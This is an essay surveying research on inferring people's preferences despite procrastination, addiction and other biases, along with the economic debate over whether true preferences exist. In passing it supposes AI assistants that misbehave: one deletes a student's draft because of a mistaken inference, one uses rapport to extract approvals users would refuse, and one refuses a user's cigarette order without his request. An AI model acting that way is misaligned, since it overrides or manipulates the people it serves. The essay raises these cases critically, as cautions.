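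In the third experiment, 50 people saw three walks by the same person. Two ended at a doughnut shop, and one, identical to Beth's detour, ended at the café. A learner that ignored time inconsistency would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the visit to the café as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues assigned a 59 per cent probability to a preference for the café, and 54 per cent of the participants also judged that the person preferred the café.

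That margin is very weak evidence. Fifty-four per cent of 50 people is 27, and if everyone had tossed a coin, 27 or more would have chosen the café about a third of the time. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 points, which already includes an even split, but for 50 answers that is only about one standard error. A 95 per cent interval would run from roughly 40 to 68 per cent. The two percentages also measure different things. If all 50 people had agreed with the model that the café was slightly more likely, and had answered accordingly, all 50 would have chosen it. The experiment does suggest that many people don't simply count choices, since 27 of them picked the café even though the walker visited it less often.

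The model's 59 per cent depends on its starting assumptions, and rises if the learner initially considers very noisy behaviour less likely. Agreement with human judges is a limited test because the judges may share a mistaken theory of temptation. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

### A promise to a friend

The same group applied the method to a simulated example of procrastination. Someone can promise to comment on a friend's paper, which takes a day of tedious work. The comments are more useful the earlier they arrive, and each day between the promise and the work carries a tiny penalty. She promises immediately, then does nothing for the remaining seven days.

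A reliable planner with consistent preferences would either help promptly or never promise, but a naive hyperbolic discounter may promise and then keep putting the work off. Evans and colleagues compared a learner that assumed consistent planning with one that also allowed for naive discounting. Both inferred that someone who had promised to help but kept putting it off cared little about helping. The learner that allowed for discounting gave the higher estimate of how much she cared, because steep discounting could explain part of the delay, while the other learner had to infer a lot of noise to explain the promise.

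Allowing for the right bias therefore helped less than it did with Alice, who finished her paper on the last day and so gave the learner evidence that she cared. The friend gets no comments, and only the promise suggests that the person meant to write them.

### Learning the bias from data

A learner that considers only hyperbolic discounting will misinterpret every other bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A learner that explained the delay by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant acting on this might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

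Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias instead. They trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, which takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a probability for every action. Once the planner is trained, the learner holds it fixed and adjusts the rewards until the planner's actions match the person's.

They needed two assumptions to escape the impossibility theorem. One is that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. That isn't enough, because it still allows the mirror-image explanation with all the rewards reversed. They therefore added either of two further assumptions:

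- The learner knows the person's rewards in some of the situations. It trains the planner on those, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the planner to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

To test both versions, they simulated twelve people on small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six of them were a perfect planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, someone who looks only a few steps ahead, someone overconfident about where each step will lead, and someone underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table gives the reward an assistant would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could have collected:

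| Simulated person | Assumes perfect planning | Assumes noise | Learns the bias, some rewards known | Learns the bias, person near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

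Learning the bias gave better averages, but the network planned only approximately. When the simulated person planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the possible reward, compared with 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. Although the exact calculation wrongly assumed consistent preferences, it recovered 96.1 per cent for the naive discounter without noise, but only 47.7 per cent with noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning the bias.

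*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* also tested a learner that had no known rewards and did not start from a perfect planner. Without these extra assumptions, the assistant collected only 2.6 per cent of the possible reward. Yet this learner was the best at predicting the actions of all twelve simulated people. For the naive discounter, it predicted 71.1 per cent of actions correctly, against 61.8 per cent for the learner that started from a perfect planner. A developer who chose between these two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

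Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah about the paper for a podcast, questioned how it used the assumption of near-optimal planning. The starting point's influence on the result depends on how long the training runs and how large its steps are. He suggested penalising the planner for moving away from the optimum, and Shah agreed that this would probably be easier to control. Filan also proposed paying a person in lottery tickets, so that some of her rewards are known in advance. If she maximises expected utility, two tickets are worth twice as much to her as one.

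It is doubtful that a bias learned from lottery tickets would apply to anything else. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since people may have separate habits for each kind of task. Present bias, for example, is weaker for money than for other rewards, so a learner that measured someone's bias with cash payments would probably underestimate their bias about exercise.

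The bias and the preference are each easier to estimate separately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl treat the rewards as known and estimate only the discount function. They use a sequence of connected decisions instead of the usual one-off choices, and they demonstrated the method on two simulated problems. Even a perfect estimate of the discount function might not be enough to find the rewards, as Skalse and Abate's example of the two dental patients showed.

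### When a bias is informative

If the learner does know the bias, it may learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Suppose a canteen customer values soup more than chips by either 1 or 2. If he chooses perfectly, he takes soup every day in both cases, and the learner can't tell how much he prefers it. If he chooses with a reliability of 1, he takes soup 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second, so the learner can tell them apart from a long enough record. Chan and colleagues prove that in choices of this kind, noisy behaviour can identify the right reward from a set of possible rewards even when perfectly rational behaviour would give the learner no information about which is right.

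Systematic biases can have the same effect. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge between two cars, and the learner has to infer how much she values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in the same way whatever her preference. One who plans three or five steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and otherwise merges normally. With four possible reward functions, identifying the right one takes 1.39 nats of information. The learner gained 0.70 from the driver who planned three steps ahead and 0.004 from the one who planned seven.

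Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality, including a form of hyperbolic discounting, in 20 randomly generated environments. Every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses led to better inferences than perfect rationality when set to its most informative strength. At other strengths, particularly extreme ones, many of the biases made inference worse.

Procrastination can be informative too. Take the earlier task with an effort of 1, a daily loss of 0.3 and a present-bias factor of 1/2, and vary the size of the reward for doing it on the first day:

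| Reward on day 1 | Consistent person acts on | Sophisticated person acts on | Naive person acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Day 1 | Day 1 | Never |
| 2.5 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Never |
| 2.8 | Day 1 | Day 3 | Never |
| 3.0 | Day 1 | Day 4 | Never |

A sophisticated person waits until her last chance to act, which comes later when the reward is larger. A learner given her bias and these four possible rewards can infer which one she faces from the day she acts. It cannot do this for the consistent person, who always acts at once, or for the naive one, who never acts. Behaviour therefore reveals the reward only if it changes with the reward, and delay alone does not guarantee that.

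The learner needs a precise model of the bias to gain this advantage, but a rougher model still helps. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a learner with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed noise. A learner that modelled someone as short-sighted also did better even when it had the wrong form of short-sightedness, for instance when it assumed steep discounting but she ignored everything beyond a few steps. They suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly on purpose when showing a robot what they want, though they have not tried this with anyone.

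### People who are still learning

Most of these methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) covers someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before she settles on thrillers. It examines what an observer can infer from seeing which films she chooses but not how much she enjoys them.

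Suppose someone is learning which film genre she enjoys most. What an observer can infer from her choices depends on how she learns. If the observer knows only that her average loss per film, compared with always picking the best genre, shrinks towards zero, the observer can do nearly as well as she does by recommending whichever genre she chose last. For example, if enjoyment of each film runs from 0 to 1 and she loses 12 points in total while exploring, these recommendations lose at most 13. But the observer can't infer how much she likes the other genres. Someone who watches only thrillers may find other genres worthless or just as good as thrillers.

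The observer can infer more if the viewer chooses by the softmax formula and her estimates of each genre approach the truth. The proposed method treats the share of films from each genre as if it reflected her final preferences. With two genres and a reliability of 1, the inferred gap in value is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their shares. If 60 of her first 100 films are thrillers, the gap is 0.41. If thrillers make up 80 per cent of the next 900, the gap for all 1,000 films is 1.27, close to the 1.39 given by the last 900 alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks as the record grows, if she learns fast enough.

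Those proofs do not cover someone whose errors persist. A naive procrastinator who never learns from broken plans keeps losing out by delaying, and in Redish's model of addiction, the smoker's estimate of a cigarette's value moves further from the pleasure it actually gives with every use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their softmax learner does not capture the limits of human rationality. They leave those limits to later work and report no data from people.

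### Foresight that varies with the situation

People may also plan further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead. A second program estimates how much weight to give each planner, based on the situation at each moment.

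The researchers fitted the model to records of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking other cars on a simulated motorway. On attempts held out of the training data, the model correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8 per cent of the drivers'. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight predicted 54.9 and 62.9 per cent.

Although the new method predicted actions better, it inferred rewards similar to the other method's. The two sets of rewards correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, only slightly below the correlations between repeated runs of the new method, which were about 0.80 and 0.87. A program that imitated the participants without inferring any rewards predicted more actions than either method, with 68.9 per cent for pedestrians and 79.4 per cent for drivers. The results support the idea that foresight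 varies, but they don't show that allowing for this variation brings a learner closer to a person's real preferences.

Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaires. Drivers who scored higher for acting on impulse showed a larger change in how far they looked ahead when another car was close, with a correlation of 0.42 after accounting for their score in the task. But this measure of foresight was not very stable when the researchers retrained the model, and the corresponding result for pedestrians could have been due to chance.

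### Learning from people who all fall short

Another recent method does without a detailed model of anyone's errors. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that the learner has an upper limit, $\epsilon_k$, on how far each person $k$ falls short of the best possible result. A candidate reward function stays in consideration if, for every person,

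$$\text{best achievable reward}-\text{reward person }k\text{ achieved}\;\le\;\epsilon_k.$$

Each additional person can rule out more candidates, even if nobody in the group performs well. One test simulated people on a grid with 20 portals, each of whom knew how to use only one portal. As the group grew from 1 to 20 people, the error in the inferred rewards fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The error of a standard method that assumes noise fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the routes most people took as the ones they wanted. The new method also did better in a test with a language model, where each of five artificial demonstrators knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools.

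The method works in these tests because the demonstrators make different mistakes, whereas smokers who want to quit tend to make the same one. Suppose smoking is worth $x$ to a man and abstaining $1-x$, and he always smokes. If he would rather abstain, he falls short of the best possible result by $1-2x$. Limiting this shortfall to 0.4 allows any $x$ of at least 0.3, so he may prefer abstaining or may value only smoking. Observing more people with the same habit and the same limit would not narrow the range. If abstaining is really worth 0.8 to him, his shortfall is 0.6, and the limit excludes the true value. To set a higher limit, the learner would already need some idea of how badly he is choosing. Kim and colleagues admit that such limits may be unavailable in practice, and suggest adjusting them by trial and error.

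None of these three papers from 2026 tests its method on procrastination or addiction. Only the study of foresight uses records of real people, and its pedestrians had just 30 seconds to cross the road. A test on procrastination seems feasible, since researchers can pay people known amounts for tedious work and check whether a method recovers those amounts from the days they work. A similar test on smokers would be much harder, because researchers can set the price of a cigarette but not how much smokers value their health.

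## Whether a true preference lies underneath

Methods that infer bias and preference together assume that people have definite preferences to find. For example, they assume that a smoker puts some particular value on his health, even though researchers can't see it. Economists have argued about this assumption for some twenty years, because policies meant to correct people's mistakes also depend on it. If a person has no settled preference about something, a better model of her errors cannot uncover one, and any preference a learning algorithm infers will partly reflect its designer's choices.

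### Choosing with time, information and calm

On one widely held view, a person really wants what she would choose or endorse after informed and unhurried thought. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein relied on a demanding version of this view in *Nudge* (2008), their book on helping people choose better, where they called for policies that make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, take the standard here to be what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Sugden (2018), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the phrase.

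An assistant could try to find out what someone wants on reflection by asking. It could show Bob, the long-term smoker, the evidence that a treatment works before asking whether he wants it. It could also hold an order for cigarettes until a craving has had time to fade. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends giving more weight to decisions that people took longer over. The paper bases this on resource rationality, the idea that many biases come from a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. A learner that adopted this idea would not need a list of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would not rule out this approach, because resource rationality is an assumption about how people go wrong.

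The assistant might instead predict what Bob would conclude if he thought about the matter for a week, though he never will. Developers could train a system to do this using judgements that people had reached after long thought. But nobody could check the prediction for Bob unless he spent the week thinking.

People don't always choose calmly, even when they have to wait for what they choose. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, whatever time of day it would be delivered. Asking people what they want has a similar weakness, because they give extra weight to whatever the question brings to mind. A question about quitting may make Bob think of his lungs, much as a bar makes him think of cigarettes.

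Bob may still reach a single answer by reflecting. If he knows that the treatment lasts, and he gives the same answer at breakfast, after work and a month later, there is little reason to doubt it, even if the answer is that he would rather smoke.

A true preference is harder to identify in procrastination. Consider the naive person who lost 0.3 of her reward with each day's delay and never did the task. If someone convinces her that she will keep putting it off, her choice is between working today, which is worth 0.5 to her, and never working, which is worth 0, so she wants the task done. But suppose an assistant can hold her to any date she names. Even though she knows all the facts both times, she picks day 1 if it asks her the day before, and day 2 if it asks her on day 1, when working on day 2 is worth 0.85 to her.

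The nobleman can be calm and well informed at both twenty and fifty and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to give his land to the peasants. More reflection would make the two conclusions agree only if he found a reason he would accept at both ages, such as the discovery that moneylenders soon take the land from the peasants.

Reflection can also create an answer that wasn't there before. The statistician Leonard Savage helped to found expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. He considered four gambles, whose prizes depend on a draw from a hundred tickets:

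| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on the last 89 tickets, and so do gambles 3 and 4. On the other eleven tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. Someone who follows the theory should therefore choose 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. Savage found that he had the common preferences too. He then asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, decided that he wouldn't, and concluded that he had been wrong to prefer gamble 4. Infante and colleagues reply that he had only consulted a third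 inclination and trusted it most. Someone who felt surer about gamble 4 could have become just as consistent by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2.

### The inner rational agent

Economists use the term "preference purification" for correcting a person's choices for bias and then serving the preferences that remain. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a version for a doctor treating an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers contradict one another. The doctor estimates how much the patient distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses, corrects for both, and acts on the corrected preferences. A learner that infers a person's bias and removes it to recover their preferences does much the same.

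Infante and colleagues object that this presupposes a rational agent inside the person. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's choices depend on things that give them no reason to choose differently. In one experiment, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 if they already owned it and were asked to sell, but at $3.12 if they were choosing between a mug and cash.
2. Purification treats such inconsistencies as errors and looks for what the person would have chosen without them.
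3. This gives usable guidance only if the underlying preference stays the same however someone presents the options, and ranks all the options that matter.
4. The preference also has to be the person's own judgement. An outside fact cannot make it consistent, in the way that price can when companies sell identical electricity under different tariffs.
5. The person must therefore be capable of some kind of reasoning that would produce consistent and complete preferences if nothing interfered with it.
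6. Psychology gives no account of such reasoning, so purification relies on an imaginary agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

The slow, deliberate system of thought may not be this agent. Infante and colleagues point out that it evolved later than the fast system and mainly supports it, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" questions whether removing errors from someone's choices would reveal a true preference. Joe eats at a cafeteria, where he takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same tastes, but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how cake and fruit would affect his health and enjoyment. If those facts don't establish which is better for him, he can take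 whichever is at the front without making any mistake in reasoning. He could force himself to adopt a fixed preference, but he might have to pick it arbitrarily, and the cafeteria's director would learn very little about Joe from it.

This objection is strongest for small choices where the person has no view about which of her decisions was wrong. Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two conflicting systems may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. They would also let the doctor use purified preferences as a simplified model for making a decision, as long as nobody claims the patient had those preferences all along.

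Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An analyst can ask which attitudes would fit together without supposing that an inner agent already holds them. This may not produce a single answer, since Savage, for example, could have made his preferences fit together in either of two ways.

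### Setting aside only mistakes

Bernheim, who worked with Rangel on addiction, agrees that we shouldn't take true preferences literally. At a given moment he may be troubled by a financial setback, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, but have no overall sense of well-being. He has to weigh these up when a choice or question requires an overall judgement, and the weights may depend on the setting.

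Bernheim still thinks that people make mistakes. In his example, Norma chooses a yellow box over a red one because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and the red box contains apples, which she likes more than pears. Bernheim calls her judgement about fruit direct, because it concerns what she wants for its own sake, and her judgement about the boxes indirect, because it concerns the means to it. Only the indirect judgement is mistaken, since it rests on a false belief. He argues that economic research has found fault only with judgements of this kind.

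Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, had already proposed a criterion that needs no true preferences. An analyst first sets aside choices in which the person misunderstood her options, perhaps because she overlooked something, remembered it wrongly or made a bad forecast. The evidence for this has to come from elsewhere, such as a test of her knowledge or findings from neuroscience. Among the remaining choices, the analyst ranks $x$ above $y$ only in this case:

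$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if she never chooses } y \text{ when } x \text{ is available.}$$

Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings are never circular, but they can leave many options unranked. If a woman values a mug at $3 in one setting and $7 in another, and neither answer rests on a mistake, the analyst concludes only that the mug is worth between $3 and $7 to her.

The sophisticated owner of the wine bottle could have a pleasure of 10 now, 16 next year or 26 the year after. Her present bias halves future pleasures, so next year's 16 counts for 8, and she never chooses next year when she could open the bottle now. The criterion therefore ranks this year above next year. It cannot rank this year against the year after, because she would wait for the 26, which counts for 13, if she could bind herself, but otherwise she opens the bottle now. A naive owner opens it next year, but an analyst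 could set aside her decision to wait because it rests on a wrong forecast.

To get a more definite answer, Bernheim and Rangel consider counting only decisions that settle the whole plan at once. Waiting for the 26 is then the only option with nothing ranked above it. But this result depends on her preferences at the outset, since by next year she would rather have 16 immediately than wait for 26. They also explain why she can't resolve the conflict by choosing which of her choices should count. She would have to make that choice in advance, and the dispute is about whether decisions made in advance deserve more weight.

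Removing mistakes can be controversial too. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value pairs of equivalent investments, one described by its final payout and the other by its rate of return. For instance, one might turn $100 into $197 after ten years, while the other pays 7 per cent a year on $100 for the same period. If someone who misunderstands compound interest values the two differently, the researchers treat her valuation of the stated payout as correct. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, objects that payouts and rates of return are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. He doubts that people without financial training first work out the facts and then apply a separate preference about waiting. His objection is much weaker if the person changes her valuation after seeing the calculation, because she has then accepted the correction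 herself.

### Judging by opportunity

Sugden proposes setting aside the search for true preferences and judging economic arrangements by the options they give people, whatever those people turn out to want. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. A larger pension is better, even though the saver can't know whether she will later spend it on a world cruise, care or finding homes for stray dogs. A financial adviser can recommend it without any view about what matters in her life. The criterion also doesn't require her preferences to be consistent.

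For the nobleman, it would favour keeping his wealth and his freedom to decide what to do with it. But he signed the document as a young man to take that freedom away. People who want help with self-control pose the same problem, because they may want some of their options removed. Sugden concedes that his book says little about them, and that his doubts about how often people acknowledge such problems were perhaps too casual. The smokers who say they want to quit and the app users who kept their time limits are some evidence that those doubts were too casual. An assistant could still stay close to Sugden's approach by offering restrictions without imposing them, since the chance to bind oneself is also an option.

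### Values, reasons and roles

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. In their model, a person evaluates her options by several values, such as health, honesty or beauty, then weighs these values against one another as far as she can and decides. Bob may value both his health and the relief and company he gets from smoking, and weigh them differently at breakfast than in a bar.

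Sometimes a person cannot weigh her values against each other. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither, yet not find them equally good. A single reward function cannot represent this, because it must either score one country higher or score them the same.

The reasons would also help an assistant in new situations. If Bob smokes mostly for company, it could suggest other ways to see his friends, but if it had learned only that he prefers cigarettes, it could do little except order more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may have learned from text roughly what many values mean, but that they would need to be part of a more structured model of human thought.

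They conclude that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences, partly because preferences change and depend on context. In their view, a system with a narrow task should meet the standards for that task. A general-purpose assistant, they argue, should meet the ideal of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate what that requires. Designers would no longer have to discover what Bob truly prefers, but people may well disagree about whether a good assistant buys cigarettes for someone who says he wants to stop.

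Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any fixed statement of values, whether a reward function or a set of written principles, becomes inadequate as AI systems grow more capable and autonomous. This is because behaviour does not establish what ought to happen, values conflict with no common scale for weighing them, and widely used systems change the world their values were meant for. Suppose designers define consent as a user's explicit approval. An assistant that has built a rapport with its users may then get approval they would otherwise have refused. Such influence could undermine a fixed norm for good assistants as easily as a fixed reward function. Spizzirri therefore wants specifications that stay open to revision, though it is unclear whether anyone can build a system that revises them well. Revision is also risky if the assistant influences the people who carry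 it out.

The law already requires fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, to act with loyalty and care towards the people whose interests they serve. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, explain that these duties apply where one party has power over another and no contract could specify everything the more powerful party should do. They think this is true of many uses of AI, but take no position on which systems the law should cover. A duty of loyalty would forbid an AI assistant from putting its maker's interests before the user's, and a duty of care would require it to follow good professional practice, as trustees must when they invest.

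Loyalty would help Nina, whose feed gains more from showing pranks than Spanish lessons. It would help Alice less with her paper, because even a perfectly loyal assistant has to decide whether working today or tomorrow is in her interest. Benthall and Shekman treat assessing a person's best interests as a separate step that designers must complete before they can make a system loyal to those interests.

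### Declining a present wish

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate does this openly, since the child isn't mistaken about enjoying it. Infante and colleagues suggest that describing adults' choices as mistakes makes interference easier to accept, because it then seems like help.

Interfering with a person's choice sometimes helps them. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. Pulling one of them back frustrates his present intention but serves his wish to cross safely. Sugden likewise accepts that consumers who know they don't read the small print may want a regulator to make the important clauses prominent. But he rejects Sunstein's argument that fuel-economy rules give car buyers what they really want, unless the buyers agree that they neglect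 fuel costs.

An assistant can apply the same test to Bob. Suppose he asks it at breakfast not to order cigarettes after six in the evening, and agrees that any change to this rule will take effect the next day. If it refuses to order them that evening, it is following his instructions. If he cancels the rule and still wants cigarettes the next day, it should order them. Without such a request, the assistant would override him by refusing, because he may be content to smoke. It could still offer him evidence and ask what he wants. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argue that rational persuasion of this kind, unlike exploiting people's psychological weaknesses, leaves them in control of their decisions.

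People can wish they had different desires without asking to be stopped from acting on the ones they have. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She may have realised this only when a colleague asked about her future. An assistant that stopped helping with her cases would be making the decision for her, but it could ask whether she wants help leaving the law.

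Some people cannot make an informed request. Bernheim and Rangel accept that nearly all the choices of a young child or a person with dementia may rest on faulty understanding, so someone else has to decide. They suggest using the choices of similar people with sound judgement, while allowing for differences in what each person feels. Jaworska would object if this replaced values that a patient with dementia still holds.

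The nobleman understands his situation and clearly asks to be released from his old document, and he would ask again after a day or a year. An assistant that refused would override a man of sound mind. If it agreed, it would break the promise he had asked for at twenty, when he foresaw this request.
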